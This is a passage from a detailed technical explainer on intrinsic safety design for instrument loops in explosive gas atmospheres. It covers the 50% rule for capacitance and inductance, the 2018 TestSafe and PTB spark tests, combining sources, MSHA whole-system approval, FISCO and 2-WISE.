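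For this loop the alternative test makes no difference, because capacitance still limits the cable to 390 metres. The test helps with sources of low voltage and high current, such as a barrier with 10 volts and a 50-ohm resistor, which can deliver 200 milliamps. In hydrogen, the barrier's Co of 3 microfarads would allow 15 kilometres of cable, but its Lo of about 0.9 millihenries would limit the cable to 900 metres. Its Lo/Ro is 71 microhenries per ohm, well above the cable default of 30, so under the alternative test inductance does not restrict the length.

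### Simple apparatus

Some field devices, known in the standards as simple apparatus, are too simple to need a certificate. Omega, an instrument supplier, lists thermocouples, resistance thermometers, LEDs and switch contacts as devices that a plant can use without certification if it wires them through an approved barrier.

A switch neither stores nor generates energy. A resistance thermometer, a piece of metal whose resistance rises with temperature, does not generate energy either. A thermocouple, made of two different metals joined at one end, does generate a voltage when heated. Such a source counts as simple apparatus only if it cannot generate more than 1.5 volts, 100 milliamps or 25 milliwatts. A thermocouple produces a few tens of millivolts, far below the voltage limit.

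Low voltage and current alone do not make a device simple. Control Design gives the example of sensors built to NAMUR, an industry standard for low-power sensors. They use very little voltage and current but are not automatically intrinsically safe, because they contain electronics that can fail or store energy.

The designer has no Ui or Ii to compare, but the capacitance and inductance of the device and cable must still stay within Co and Lo. A switch has almost no capacitance or inductance, so the 28-volt barrier could take 415 metres of default cable.

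The designer also has to make sure that the device does not get too hot, which Pepperl+Fuchs say people often neglect when assessing simple apparatus. Suppose that a resistance thermometer is connected directly to the 28-volt barrier and warms by 100 °C for every watt it receives. It normally carries a tiny current, but after a fault it could receive up to 0.65 watts and warm by 65 °C. In surroundings at 40 °C it would reach 105 °C, which is within the T4 limit of 135 °C, but on a pipe at 90 °C it would reach 155 °C and exceed the limit. The designer therefore has to know the temperature of the process as well as that of the air.

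A switch or terminal gives off very little heat and rarely needs this calculation. For other devices, a new mandatory annex in the 2024 IEC installation standard has a table of how much power simple apparatus may dissipate at different surrounding temperatures. The annex also covers insulation, separation from other circuits, enclosures and documentation. Martin Thedens, who chairs the IEC committee on explosive atmospheres, writes in *Edition 6 of IEC 60079-14 is here* (2024) that the change brought the rules for simple apparatus into line with the apparatus standard.

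### Will the loop work?

A loop that passes all five comparisons may still leave the transmitter with too little voltage to work, so the designer has to check this separately.

At 20 milliamps, the barrier's 300-ohm resistor drops 6 volts. Many controllers measure the current through a 250-ohm resistor, which drops another 5 volts, and 300 metres of the 1.5 mm² cable drops about 0.15. With a 24-volt supply, this leaves about 12.9 volts for the transmitter. That is enough for a transmitter that needs 12 volts, but one that needs 14 could draw only about 18 milliamps before its supply voltage fell too low.

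Such a loop might pass a test at low pressure, because a smaller current drops less voltage across the resistors. As the pressure rose, the signal would stop increasing at about 87% of the range, or the transmitter might shut down. The loop could not ignite the gas, but the operators might not see that the pressure in the tank was dangerously high.

Changing a barrier to make a loop safe can make this problem worse. The 330-ohm barrier that solved the power problem above drops another 0.6 volts, which leaves about 12.3 volts. An isolator with a transistor limiter would leave more voltage, but its power may be too high for a device with a low Pi.

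The permitted length of a cable also doesn't show whether the instrument will work. In the example from Pepperl+Fuchs, the source operates at only 10.5 volts and may have 2.41 microfarads connected to it, enough for 12 kilometres of default cable. The guide warns that at such lengths the designer should check that the loop works, by a test or a separate electrical analysis. The rest of the example uses 200 metres.

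### The record and who signs it

The IEC requires a descriptive system document for every intrinsically safe system. It contains a block diagram of all the apparatus, including simple apparatus, and the wiring between them. For each part in the hazardous area, the designer states the gas group, level of protection, temperature class and permitted surrounding temperature. The document also gives the cable's values and their source, the earthing points on which safety depends, and the highest voltage (Um) permitted on the safe side of the barrier. The designer confirms that any simple apparatus in the loop qualifies as such.

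The document ends with the result of the assessment and the technical reasons why the combination is safe. It needs a unique number so that others can refer to it. For the hydrogen loop, the table above would make up most of the justification, together with the two certificates and a note that the cable values are defaults.

The manufacturer writes a control drawing before knowing where the product will be installed, whereas the loop's designer writes the descriptive system document for one particular installation.

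No laboratory has to approve the result. According to IEC, the designer could be a manufacturer, a specialist consultant or a member of the plant's own staff. The 2010 edition of the system standard required the designer to sign and date the document. The 2020 edition dropped this requirement, and IEC classed the change as minor or editorial. But a plant that later finds a mistake may want to know who made the calculation, so there is a good case for keeping the signature as a local rule.

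IEC does require designers to be competent. Its 2024 installation standard has a mandatory annex on the knowledge and skills they need and how to assess them. Local law or company policy may also require formal approval. Control Design reports that most sites require the document and use it for the initial sign-off and later audits and maintenance.

The paperwork also has to match what the electricians install. The installation standard now has "initial inspection" in its title. Thedens says this is to emphasise that the first inspection, before the equipment goes into use, is part of the installation. For the hydrogen loop, an inspector would check that the barrier and transmitter are the models in the document and that the cable is no longer than 390 metres.

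## When is comparing the limits not enough?

The hydrogen loop that passed the five comparisons had a single resistor-limited barrier and a transmitter with almost no inductance. If either changes, a loop can pass all five and still be unsafe. This can happen even though both certificates are correct, because the danger comes from a combination that neither laboratory examined.

### Capacitance and inductance in the same device

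Laboratories test for Co and Lo separately, but real loops contain both capacitance and inductance. When a wire breaks, a coil releases its energy into the spark, and a charged capacitor in the same loop can keep driving current through the coil. The spark may then carry more energy than it did in either of the separate tests.

Every loop fed by the 28-volt barrier can be plotted as a point on a graph, with capacitance on the horizontal axis and inductance on the vertical. The experiments establish that 83 nanofarads is safe with no inductance, and that 4.1 millihenries is safe with no capacitance. A loop passes the comparisons if its point lies anywhere in the rectangle bounded by these two values, including the far corner, where the loop has both 83 nanofarads and 4.1 millihenries. With the safety factor included, the capacitance at that corner stores 73 microjoules and the inductance another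 40, each the most the tables permit on its own. The actual boundary of the safe region runs between the two points on the axes and excludes that corner.

If the boundary were a straight line, a rectangle with sides of half Co and half Lo would touch the line's midpoint with one corner and otherwise lie inside the safe region. The standards adopted this fix, which Pepperl+Fuchs call the 50% rule.

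The rule applies to "lumped" capacitance and inductance, which are concentrated in a component rather than spread along a cable. The current wording is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres Part 11 Equipment Protection by Intrinsic Safety “i”* (2024), which reproduces the IEC's 2023 apparatus standard. The designer adds up the capacitance and inductance of everything in the circuit except the cable. If the total capacitance is at least 1% of Co and the total inductance is at least 1% of Lo, the designer halves both limits. If either is below 1%, the full limits apply. Ignoring such a small amount makes little difference, because on a straight-line boundary a loop with 1% of Lo could still have 99% of Co.

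After halving, the permitted capacitance may not exceed 600 nanofarads for group IIC, or 1 microfarad for IIA, IIB and mines. This cap, which the straight line doesn't explain, suggests that the real boundary bends inward at low voltages, where Co is large, and that halving alone would not be enough there.

A loop is exempt if all of its capacitance or all of its inductance is in its cable, because a spark at one point cannot release the energy stored along the whole cable at once. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, tested this for a standard design of digital field network. Pepperl+Fuchs reports that up to 1,000 metres of cable, with properties within a set range, did not affect the network's safety. The cable still counts towards the totals that the designer compares with the halved limits.

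### What the rule does to the hydrogen loop

For the 28-volt barrier, 1% of Co is 0.83 nanofarads and 1% of Lo is 41 microhenries. The original transmitter has a Ci of 5 nanofarads, which is over the threshold, but its Li of 10 microhenries is not, so the full limits apply. Now suppose the plant buys a transmitter that is identical except for an Li of 100 microhenries:

| | Li = 10 µH | Li = 100 µH |
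|---|---|---|
| Permitted capacitance | 83 nF | 41.5 nF |
| Permitted inductance | 4.1 mH | 2.05 mH |
| Capacitance left for the cable | 78 nF | 36.5 nF |
| Longest default cable | 390 m | about 180 m |

The 300-metre cable now fails because the total capacitance is 65 nanofarads, above the limit of 41.5. The inductance is 0.4 millihenries, still far below both its new limit of 2.05 and the original 4.1. A designer who made only the original five comparisons would see nothing wrong.

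The rule is crude near its threshold. A transmitter with 40 microhenries could have 390 metres of cable, but a nearly identical one with 42 could have only about 180. If the boundary were a straight line, a transmitter with 100 microhenries could still have about 380 metres, ignoring the cable's own inductance. But the straight line is only an illustration, and no certificate gives the real boundary.

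The designer can keep the 300 metres in several ways. A cable with 100 nanofarads per kilometre would reduce the total capacitance to 35 nanofarads, which passes. A transmitter with a Ci below 0.83 nanofarads would restore the full limits for any transmitter inductance that kept the total inductance below Lo. The apparatus standard also allows a spark test of the actual combination, or an analysis showing that the combination keeps the required safety factor, for example because a capacitor always diverts the coil's energy away from the spark.

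The cap matters only for low-voltage sources. In an example from Pepperl+Fuchs, a 10.5-volt source permits 2.41 microfarads and 210 millihenries. It feeds a level switch with 0.3 microfarads and 5 millihenries. Both exceed 1% of the permitted values, so the permitted capacitance is halved to 1.205 microfarads, which the cap reduces to 0.6 in group IIC. With 200 metres of cable, the total capacitance is 0.34 microfarads, so the loop passes. The 2013 installation standard contained the 50% rule but referred readers to the system standard for the cap, so a designer using only the installation standard could have allowed twice the proper capacitance.

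A designer also has to check whether the manufacturer has already halved the values. Under the 2023 apparatus standard, a manufacturer that publishes reduced limits for lumped capacitance and inductance has to say so in the certificate or instructions. The designer can then use those limits without halving them again.

### How long the gap stood

The fourth edition of the IEC's installation standard introduced the 50% rule in 2007, and Europe adopted that edition in 2008. The entity concept was in use by March 1987, so for at least twenty years designers could match separately certified parts without a clear rule for circuits with both lumped inductance and lumped capacitance. Pepperl+Fuchs write that people had misunderstood Co and Lo "for many years" before 2007. The IEC lists requirements for such circuits among the changes in the 2010 edition of its system standard.

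The reason for the change is less clear. Pepperl+Fuchs explains the hazard but does not attribute the rule to any particular experiment or accident. Some specialists probably understood the interaction well before 2007. PTB had developed diagrams for combining unusual power sources, which considered capacitance and inductance together by giving the permitted capacitance for a stated inductance. The first edition of the system standard, IEC's *Electrical apparatus for explosive gas atmospheres*, already had an annex on such sources in 2003. The knowledge may have been slow to reach the check that designers used for ordinary loops.

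Old loops can still have the problem. In *Is there a form for calculating intrinsic safety*, R. STAHL, a German maker of explosion-protected equipment, says plants may keep using barriers and transmitters certified to the older European standard, EN 50020, but must check whether the field device has both a Ci and an Li, and reassess the loop if it does. People also overlook this combination in new designs. It is the first error listed in R. STAHL's *Five common errors when proving intrinsic safety*.

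### Current and capacitance together

Besides leaving out inductance, the experiments behind Co charged the capacitor through a resistor of several thousand ohms, so the power source contributed almost nothing to the spark. A real barrier has a resistor of perhaps 300 ohms, so it can recharge the capacitor far more quickly.

In 2018 the Australian laboratory TestSafe tested the limits of two certified sources in combination. The results appear in *Document for discussion at the 2018 ExTAG Cannes meeting* (2018), issued by IECEx, the IEC's international certification system. Both certificates permitted 4.15 microfarads at 25.2 volts for mines. One source could deliver 93 milliamps and the other 184. Inductance was below 1% of Lo, so the 50% rule did not apply and the circuits met every published limit. Both circuits still caused explosions in the spark test apparatus.

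TestSafe applied the safety factor of 1.5 by using a gas mixture that ignites more easily than mine gas. The explosions therefore show that the circuits lacked the required margin, but not that they would ignite the gas in a mine.

PTB then measured the effect in hydrogen, with no added safety factor, in its *Short study on simple capacitive circuits with low decoupling resistance* (2018). It compared a high resistance with the lowest the tables permit, and counted how many times the contacts met, on average, before the gas ignited. It then lowered the voltage until the chance of ignition was back to about one in a thousand per contact, the level on which the tables are based.

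| Capacitance | Starting voltage | Contacts before ignition, high resistance | Contacts before ignition, low resistance | Voltage after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 nF | 40 V | 440 | 17 | 36 V |
| 272 nF | 28 V | 1,639 | 26 | 25 V |
| 900 nF | 20 V | 370 | 16 | 17.2 V |
| 3 µF | 15 V | 2,890 | 189 | 14 V |

The low resistance made ignition roughly 15 to 60 times as likely per contact because it let the capacitor recharge while the wire was still scraping across the disc, so each turn of the apparatus produced many more sparks at full energy. The extra current from the source was not the direct cause, since the capacitor alone discharged several amps.

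TestSafe and PTB disagreed about how much this matters, although their figures are consistent. PTB pointed out that cutting the voltage by a factor of only 1.07 to 1.16 offset the effect. Because that is less than the safety factor of 1.5, and PTB knew of no fatal accidents, it proposed no action on equipment already in use. TestSafe replied that a small change in voltage corresponds to a large change in the other limits. At 17.2 volts, the tables permit 1,660 nanofarads and 770 milliamps, but the circuit PTB found acceptable had only 900 nanofarads and 400 milliamps, about half of each.

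Dividing the 1.5 safety factor by PTB's factors gives an actual voltage margin of 1.3 to 1.4. TestSafe estimated the margin at 1.3 or less. If the hydrogen loop's barrier behaved like PTB's 94-nanofarad circuit, its margin would be about 1.35 with the full 83 nanofarads connected.

TestSafe proposed extending the 50% rule to current and capacitance. As set out in IECEx's *Draft ExTAG Decision Sheet ExTAG/522C/CD* (2019), the extended rule would have required a spark test whenever either reached half the value in the tables. This would have affected a great many barriers. The 28-volt barrier's 93 milliamps, for example, is more than three-quarters of the 120 the table permits. UL objected that the loss of margin was slight and that current practice was safe enough. IECEx's *Compilation of comments and observations on ExTAG/522B/CD* (2019) records that the committee that maintains the apparatus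 standard also disagreed, and decided in April 2019 that the next edition would let assessors use the current and capacitance tables independently. The 2023 edition does so, and cites the large safety factors behind the capacitance data.

For hydrogen, PTB's measurements support that decision. They are weaker evidence for mines, where TestSafe's explosions occurred, because PTB did not test the other gas groups. In both cases, designers who use the full Co are using up part of a safety factor that they may believe is intact.

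### Two sources in one circuit

A field device may need two barriers, such as one for power and one for an output signal. Each barrier may pass the five comparisons with the device, but if a fault joins the two circuits, both barriers feed the same spark.

Suppose two of the 28-volt barriers are connected in parallel on the hydrogen tank. Each can deliver 93 milliamps, so together they can deliver 187 at the same 28 volts. The table for hydrogen permits 120 milliamps at that voltage, or 180 with no safety factor. Two barriers that are safe on their own could therefore ignite the gas together, even with no capacitance or inductance connected.

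The solution is to replace the sources, on paper, with one equivalent source and then check the loop as usual. The IEC's installation standard and system standard each give a different method for doing this with linear sources. Pepperl+Fuchs compares the two methods using one source of 10 volts and 10 milliamps and another of 20 volts and 20 milliamps. Both are linear, with Po values of 25 and 100 milliwatts. Dividing voltage by current gives each an internal resistance of 1,000 ohms.

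In series, the voltages add up to 30 V. The installation standard uses the larger of the two currents, 20 mA. The system standard uses the current given by the total voltage and total resistance, 30 V / 2,000 Ω = 15 mA.

When the two sources are connected in parallel, their currents add up to 30 milliamps. Under the installation standard, the combined voltage is the larger of the two, 20 volts. Under the system standard, it is the voltage at the joined terminals, where the higher-voltage source drives current back into the other: (*U*₁*R*₂ + *U*₂*R*₁) / (*R*₁ + *R*₂) = 15 V.

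| Connection | Method | Voltage | Current | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | Installation standard | 30 V | 20 mA | 150 mW |
| Series | System standard | 30 V | 15 mA | 112.5 mW |
| Parallel | Installation standard | 20 V | 30 mA | 150 mW |
| Parallel | System standard | 15 V | 30 mA | 112.5 mW |

The installation standard's method overstates the power, since the two sources can deliver only 125 milliwatts together. Pepperl+Fuchs consider the system standard's method more realistic. But the installation standard's method also covers cases where only one source is acting. If a short circuit bypasses the 10-volt source in the series connection, the other delivers 20 milliamps, not 15. If the 10-volt source comes loose in the parallel connection, the field device receives 20 volts, not 15. A designer who uses the system standard's figures should therefore also check the stronger source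 on its own.

The Co and Lo on each certificate don't apply to the combination, because they depend on the voltage or current of a single source. The designer has to find new values from the ignition data. For the series connection in hydrogen, the safety factor raises 30 volts to 45 and 20 milliamps to 30. At 45 volts, Pepperl+Fuchs read a capacitance limit of about 60 nanofarads from the curve and 66 from the more exact table. At 30 milliamps, solving ½*L* × (0.03 A)² = 40 µJ gives an inductance limit of 89 millihenries. The 10-volt source alone may have 3 microfarads connected to it, about 45 times the 66-nanofarad limit for the combination.

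If it is uncertain how a fault would join the circuits, the designer has to consider both connections. The series connection has the higher voltage, so it sets Co at 66 nanofarads. The parallel connection has the higher current, so it sets Lo. At 30 milliamps, or 45 with the safety factor, the same formula gives an Lo of 39.5 millihenries. The designer then makes the five comparisons against the new limits and applies the 50% rule to them if the field device has both enough capacitance and enough inductance.

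The IEC worked on circuits with several sources before it worked on lumped capacitance and inductance. DIN's *Document on combinations of power supplies* lists an IEC project that began in March 2000 as a possible addition to the system standard, and the 2003 edition of that standard had an annex on such circuits. The annex was mandatory in 2010 but is guidance in the current edition, from 2025.

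### Why two ia sources make an ib circuit

According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a combination that a designer has calculated this way reaches level ib at most, even if both sources have ia certificates. It therefore can't go into Zone 0.

The Uo and Io of an ia source already allow for two faults, so adding the values of two such sources allows for four, which is more than level ia requires. The number of faults therefore doesn't explain the lower level.

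A better explanation is that each source can push current or voltage into the other, which the calculation leaves out. In the series example, a short circuit across the field wires drives 15 milliamps through both sources. The laboratory that certified the 10-volt source assumed that no more than 10 milliamps would flow through its resistor. At 10 milliamps, the 1,000-ohm resistor dissipates 100 milliwatts, so it needs a rating of at least 150 milliwatts. At 15 milliamps, it dissipates 225 milliwatts, which could exceed its rating. The assessor could then no longer rule out a short circuit in the resistor.

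The certificates don't give the ratings of the parts inside, so a designer who has only the certificates cannot check this, but a laboratory with the drawings of both sources can. Pepperl+Fuchs therefore say that a circuit with several sources may go into Zone 0 if an outside body has certified it as such and the certificate or control drawing clearly allows it. Similarly, the 2023 edition of the apparatus standard includes the system standard's curves for assessing unusual sources, with a note that the restriction to ib doesn't apply when a laboratory uses them to assess apparatus.

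The explanation is incomplete, because an overloaded resistor could also undermine level ib. The restriction looks more like a cautious compromise than a result of counting faults. A designer should check with the manufacturers whether each source can withstand the other, even where level ib is enough.

### Sources that are not linear

The methods above depend on each source having a fixed internal resistance, which isolators with transistor limiters lack. Some of these isolators hold their full voltage until the current reaches its limit, which makes a rectangle on a graph of voltage against current. In others, the voltage falls steadily as the current rises to the limit, which makes a trapezoid.

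Rectangular sources, which hold their full voltage up to the current limit, are much more likely to ignite gas than their Uo and Io suggest. In hydrogen, a linear 15-volt source is allowed to deliver 900 milliamps. The apparatus standard's table for rectangular supplies to digital field networks permits only 133 milliamps at the same voltage, and 75 at 17.5 volts. An isolator that held 28 volts up to 93 milliamps would almost certainly fail in hydrogen, although a barrier with the same Uo and Io passes.

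Adding sources by formula also gives the wrong power. Suppose a rectangular source of 10 volts and 20 milliamps is in series with a linear source of 20 volts and 20 milliamps. The highest voltage is 30 volts and the highest current is 20 milliamps, so the rule for linear sources, which takes a quarter of their product, would give 150 milliwatts. But at 15 milliamps the rectangular source still supplies 10 volts and the linear source supplies 5 volts, so the pair delivers 225 milliwatts.

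PTB's repair is to do the addition on a graph. Its method, published as report ThEx-10, is in an annex to the system standard, and Pepperl+Fuchs describe the steps:

1. Draw the voltage of each source against its current.
2. Combine the curves. For sources in series, add the voltages at each current; for sources in parallel, add the currents at each voltage. If a fault could connect them either way, draw both results.
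3. Choose the printed diagram for the gas group and for at least the total inductance of the cable and field device. There are diagrams for 0.15, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 millihenries.
4. Check the combined curve against two limits on the diagram. The curve must not cross the solid line, which is the limit for rectangular sources. The point at the highest voltage and highest current must lie below the dashed line, which is the limit for linear sources.
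5. Find the permitted capacitance. The diagram has a further pair of solid and dashed lines for each of several capacitances, and the largest one that passes the same two checks is the new Co.

Pepperl+Fuchs show how to read the diagram using a single linear source of 22 volts and 97 milliamps, in group IIC with 2 millihenries. The source passes both inductance checks. At 100 nanofarads, its curve stays clear of the solid line, but the point at 22 volts and 97 milliamps is above the dashed line, so it fails one of the two capacitance checks. At 70 nanofarads it passes both, so the circuit may have 70 nanofarads and 2 millihenries at the same time.

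These values already account for capacitance and inductance acting together, so the designer doesn't halve them. For the same source, the ordinary formula gives an Lo of 3.8 millihenries with no capacitance, nearly twice the diagram's limit with 70 nanofarads present. The 50% rule halves that to 1.9 millihenries, so the two methods agree closely on inductance in this case.

The method allows only one non-linear source in the circuit, and the result is again level of protection ib at best. The diagrams cover groups IIB and IIC. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of the apparatus standard allows laboratories to use the IIB curves for IIA gases and mines, where they are conservative. The diagrams are drawn for fixed inductances, which can be restrictive because a loop with 1.1 millihenries needs the 2-millihenry diagram.

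The diagrams deal only with sparks, so the designer also has to find the maximum power from the combined curve, compare it with the field device's Pi, and check whether one source could damage the other. Pepperl+Fuchs warns that the method takes practice and a close knowledge of the standards. R. STAHL sells such calculations as a service, especially for circuits with several sources. A plant can avoid many of them by choosing a standard design that a laboratory has already shown to be safe.

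## How does matching parts compare with testing whole systems and with standard designs?

Matching entity parameters is one of three ways to show that a loop is safe. A laboratory can instead examine the whole loop, which is how American coal mines get their equipment approved. Or an industry can agree on a standard design, with fixed limits for every part, so that any parts made for it can be connected safely.

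The routes differ most when something changes. Suppose a manufacturer can no longer buy a component and has to redesign a barrier that plants use with fifty models of transmitter:

| | Whole system | Matched parts | Standard design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory examines | The complete loop | Each part, against limits its manufacturer chose | Each part, against limits that are the same for everyone |
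| What the designer checks | That the parts are the approved ones | The five comparisons and the special cases | The type of each part, the number of parts and the cable |
| After the barrier changes | Fifty new evaluations | One new evaluation, then new comparisons if its limits changed | One new evaluation |

### Whole-system approval

No electrical equipment may enter a gassy American mine until the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has approved it. MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024) describes the process. The manufacturer submits drawings, specifications and a sample of the fully assembled product. MSHA checks the design, may take the sample apart to compare it with the drawings, and reviews test results from its own laboratory or an independent one. The manufacturer then puts an MSHA plate on the product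 and must submit any later change for approval.

MSHA's own criteria treat a product made of several connected devices as a single apparatus. The assessor applies up to two faults anywhere in the system and checks that the energy stays within the limit.

The advantage of assessing a whole system is that the assessor knows exactly which parts feed which. The drawings show whether a coil and a capacitor are in the same circuit and whether a fault could join two sources. Under the entity concept, designers worked for at least twenty years without a clear rule for circuits that contain both a coil and a capacitor.

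The disadvantages are the delay and cost of a new evaluation whenever a component becomes obsolete. Many manufacturers also keep two versions of the same product, one for American mines and one for other industries. Consol Energy, a coal company, told MSHA that long delays discourage manufacturers from seeking approval. These complaints and estimates indicate the direction of the effects but not their size. Calder and colleagues give no cost figures, and MSHA could not quantify the benefits of its new rule because it had no access to the manufacturers' data.

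### Does matching cover more faults?

Calder and colleagues argue that the entity concept is both cheaper and stricter than MSHA's practice. MSHA applies two faults to the system as a whole. Under the entity concept, assessors apply two faults to the barrier to establish Uo and Io, and two more to the transmitter in a separate assessment, so Calder and colleagues count four faults for a loop with two devices.

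No laboratory puts all four faults into one loop, so the claim rests on an inference. Suppose the barrier has five components that can fail and the transmitter has twenty. MSHA's assessor has 300 pairs of faults to consider: 10 inside the barrier, 190 inside the transmitter and 100 with one fault in each. Separate assessments consider only the first 200, but they establish that the barrier stays within Uo and Io under any of its 10 pairs and that the transmitter stays safe at Ui and Ii under any of its 190. If the limits match, the loop can withstand any barrier pair together with any transmitter pair, which makes 1,900 combinations of four faults. It can also withstand the 100 mixed pairs that nobody examined, because each laboratory considers single faults too.

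This works only if the transmitter's laboratory applies the full input as well as two faults. Pepperl+Fuchs confirm that the international standard requires both at level ia.

The older American rule was weaker. Under clause 2.6.1 of the 1988 edition of UL 913, a laboratory assessing the field device counts the source's maximum output as one of the faults, which leaves only one for the device itself. Certification of a two-device loop then covers three faults, not four, and does not cover two faults in the transmitter while the barrier delivers its maximum output. The count of four is right for loops certified to the international standard, which Calder and colleagues want MSHA to accept, but one too high for loops certified under the 1988 rule.

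The international standard also has a larger safety factor. Calder and colleagues report that the IEC standard uses a factor of 2.25 on energy, while MSHA uses 1.5. However, MSHA assumes a supply voltage 20% above nominal, while the IEC adds only the supply's stated tolerance, normally 10%. A capacitor stores 1.19 times as much energy at 120% of a voltage as at 110%, so the higher assumed voltage makes MSHA's factor equivalent to about 1.8, which is still below 2.25.

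They found MSHA stricter on only one other point, the separation of safe and unsafe circuits inside a relay. They sorted the differences that matter for mains-powered systems into nine categories and found the IEC requirements at least as strict in the other seven.

Their case has two weaknesses. It compares the texts of standards and includes no ignition tests, and Calder had helped lead the committees that wrote the standards he was recommending. Counting faults also cannot reveal a hazard that the published limits leave out. The circuits that exploded in TestSafe's laboratory met every published limit. Those limits did not account for current and capacitance together, and assuming more faults in each device would not have changed that.

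### What MSHA has accepted since

MSHA proposed to accept outside standards in November 2020 and issued the final rule in December 2024. Since January 9, 2025, manufacturers have been able to use eight American standards in place of MSHA's own criteria. These include the American versions of the IEC's apparatus and system standards. MSHA cited the paper by Calder and colleagues as evidence that they protect miners at least as well as its existing requirements.

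MSHA's rule accepts intrinsically safe equipment only at level ia. Several manufacturers and government mine safety researchers at NIOSH had asked MSHA to accept lower levels too. One manufacturer said that typical intrinsically safe mining products are level ib and must be switched off when an explosive atmosphere forms. MSHA replied that the lower levels would protect miners less than its existing rules do.

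MSHA had also planned to accept six standards in their original IEC form, but dropped them after UL objected. UL argued that the IEC series permits less robust wiring and that the IEC's certification scheme requires a factory audit only every 18 months. The American programme requires at least four visits a year. UL publishes American versions of these standards, so it had a commercial interest. But MSHA added another concern, which applies to any method of matching parts. An electrician might connect a component approved under an American standard to one approved under an IEC standard, believing them compatible, when the two had passed different tests.

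The approval process has not changed. MSHA now allows each component to meet the outside standards, but it still approves only "a completely assembled electrical machine or accessory". Several companies asked it to accept a laboratory's certificate as sufficient, and it refused, saying that the law makes it responsible for miners' safety. A manufacturer can presumably use entity parameters to justify a combination in its application, since the system standard provides for this. But it must still submit the change if it later replaces one certified part with another, so MSHA has accepted the standards that contain the entity concept without accepting the concept's main benefit.

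The rule also names specific editions of the standards, from 2013 and 2014 for the apparatus standard and 2011 for the system standard. MSHA has promised to review newer editions, but each will need its own rulemaking, and the rulemaking for this rule took four years.

### Why networks needed something else

Ian Verhappen, a consultant on industrial networks, considers the entity concept well suited to one source and one field device. On a fieldbus, a digital network in which many instruments share one pair of wires, he writes that the number of combinations to verify "quickly grows exponentially". With fifty models of instrument on the market, there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose eight instruments for one network, if the same model can be used more than once.

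A designer needs to check only the combination the plant will use, but every added instrument changes the totals for all the others. Suppose the 28-volt barrier feeds several instruments in hydrogen, each with a Ci of 5 nanofarads and an Li of 10 microhenries. Four instruments add up to 20 nanofarads and 40 microhenries. The inductance is just under 1% of Lo, so the full limits apply and the network can have 315 metres of default cable. A fifth instrument raises the inductance to 50 microhenries. The 50% rule then halves the permitted capacitance to 41.5 nanofarads, of which the instruments use 25. That leaves room for only about 80 metres of cable, so the plant might have to rewire the network to add one thermometer.

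Manufacturers took the problem to PTB, according to Control Global's *FISCO is Fortified Intrinsic Safety*. PTB's tests led to the Fieldbus Intrinsically Safe Concept, or FISCO. A network qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- Only one device supplies power, at no more than 17.5 volts.
- Every other device is passive, so it can draw power but not feed any back.
- Every field device can safely receive 17.5 volts, 380 milliamps and 5.32 watts.
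- No device has a Ci above 5 nanofarads or an Li above 10 microhenries.
- There are at most 32 devices.
- The cable's properties are within a set range and, for group IIC, its length is no more than 1 kilometre.

The voltage, current and power comparisons are now true by definition, because no permitted source can exceed what every permitted device must accept. The designer doesn't add up capacitance and inductance, because each device contributes very little, a spark cannot draw all of a long cable's energy at once, and PTB's tests covered the combination. There is only one source and the devices are passive, so there are no sources to combine. PROCESS Worldwide's *PROFIBUS — Simple and Safe in Explosion Hazard Zones* explains that if every component has a FISCO certificate, the bill of materials is the proof of intrinsic safety.

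Like MSHA, PTB in effect examined whole systems, but its results apply to an entire family of networks, including ones with instruments nobody had yet designed.

### What the standard design costs

An instrument can join a FISCO network only if it meets the standard's fixed requirements. The transmitter in the earlier worked example has exactly the permitted 5 nanofarads and 10 microhenries, and its Ui of 30 volts is more than enough. But it can accept only 120 milliamps and 0.9 watts, so it could not join a FISCO network, even one whose source delivered less than that. The manufacturer would have to redesign it to accept more current and power, even though it might never be connected to a source that delivered them.

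Some manufacturers certify a product for both routes. A Pepperl+Fuchs surge protector, for example, may receive up to 24 volts and 500 milliamps in an ordinary intrinsically safe circuit, but in a FISCO circuit its limits are the standard 17.5 volts, 380 milliamps and 5.32 watts. A designer has to use the limits for the type of circuit being built.

As with entity parameters, a safe network may still not work. Pepperl+Fuchs give a safe cable length of 1,000 metres for one network switch with FISCO outputs, but a working length of only 120 metres, because the signal reflects off the far end of the cable, where nothing absorbs it.

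### How much more power FISCO permits

The other reason for FISCO was the need for more power. When fieldbus was new, an entity supply could run only three or four instruments on each network, according to Fierce Sensors' *More Fieldbus Power for Hazardous Location Applications*. The entity calculation treated the cable's capacitance and inductance as if concentrated in one place, so it limited the source's power more than safety required.

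The FISCO power limit of 5.32 watts equals 14 volts multiplied by 380 milliamps. A source at 17.5 volts has to deliver less current, so no source reaches the voltage, current and power limits at once.

The limits are much lower in hydrogen. A rectangular source may deliver 133 milliamps at 15 volts, which is 2.0 watts, or 75 milliamps at 17.5 volts, which is 1.3 watts. A FISCO supply for hydrogen can therefore provide two to three times the 28-volt barrier's 0.65 watts. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the barrier was not designed for fieldbus.

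Instrumentation Tools' *Intrinsically Safe Fieldbus* says a typical instrument draws 15 to 26 milliamps. At 20 milliamps each, 133 milliamps is enough for six instruments and 380 is enough for nineteen. The limit of 32 devices therefore cannot be reached in hydrogen and is hard to reach elsewhere.

The trade organisation PROFIBUS calls FISCO's power only "slightly elevated" compared with an entity supply and recommends it for small areas. That assessment seems fair for hydrogen but too harsh for gases that are harder to ignite. For larger networks, PROFIBUS promotes the high-power trunk. Its trunk carries more energy than intrinsic safety allows, so it relies on another kind of protection, and only the spurs are intrinsically safe. Electricians can work on a live spur but not on a live trunk.

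### 2-WISE

The newest standard design is 2-WISE, or 2-wire intrinsically safe Ethernet. It allows a recent version of Ethernet to be used in explosive gas. This version runs at 10 megabits per second over a single pair of wires, which can also power the instrument. The IEC published 2-WISE in February 2021 as a technical specification, a form it uses when a subject is still developing or members cannot yet agree on a full standard. In September 2025 an amendment to the system standard added 2-WISE as a mandatory annex, next to the one for FISCO.

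A 2-WISE cable connects just two ports, one at each end, with up to two auxiliary devices, such as surge protectors, in between. Ethernet-APL's *The Physical Layer and Installation*, a guide to the version of this Ethernet for process plants, places 2-WISE on the spurs, which run from a network switch to the instruments. The IEC specification defines four types of port:

| Type of port | What it may deliver | What it must accept | Highest Ci | Highest Li |
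|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power source | 14 to 17.5 V, 380 mA, 5.32 W | Not specified | 5 nF | 10 µH |
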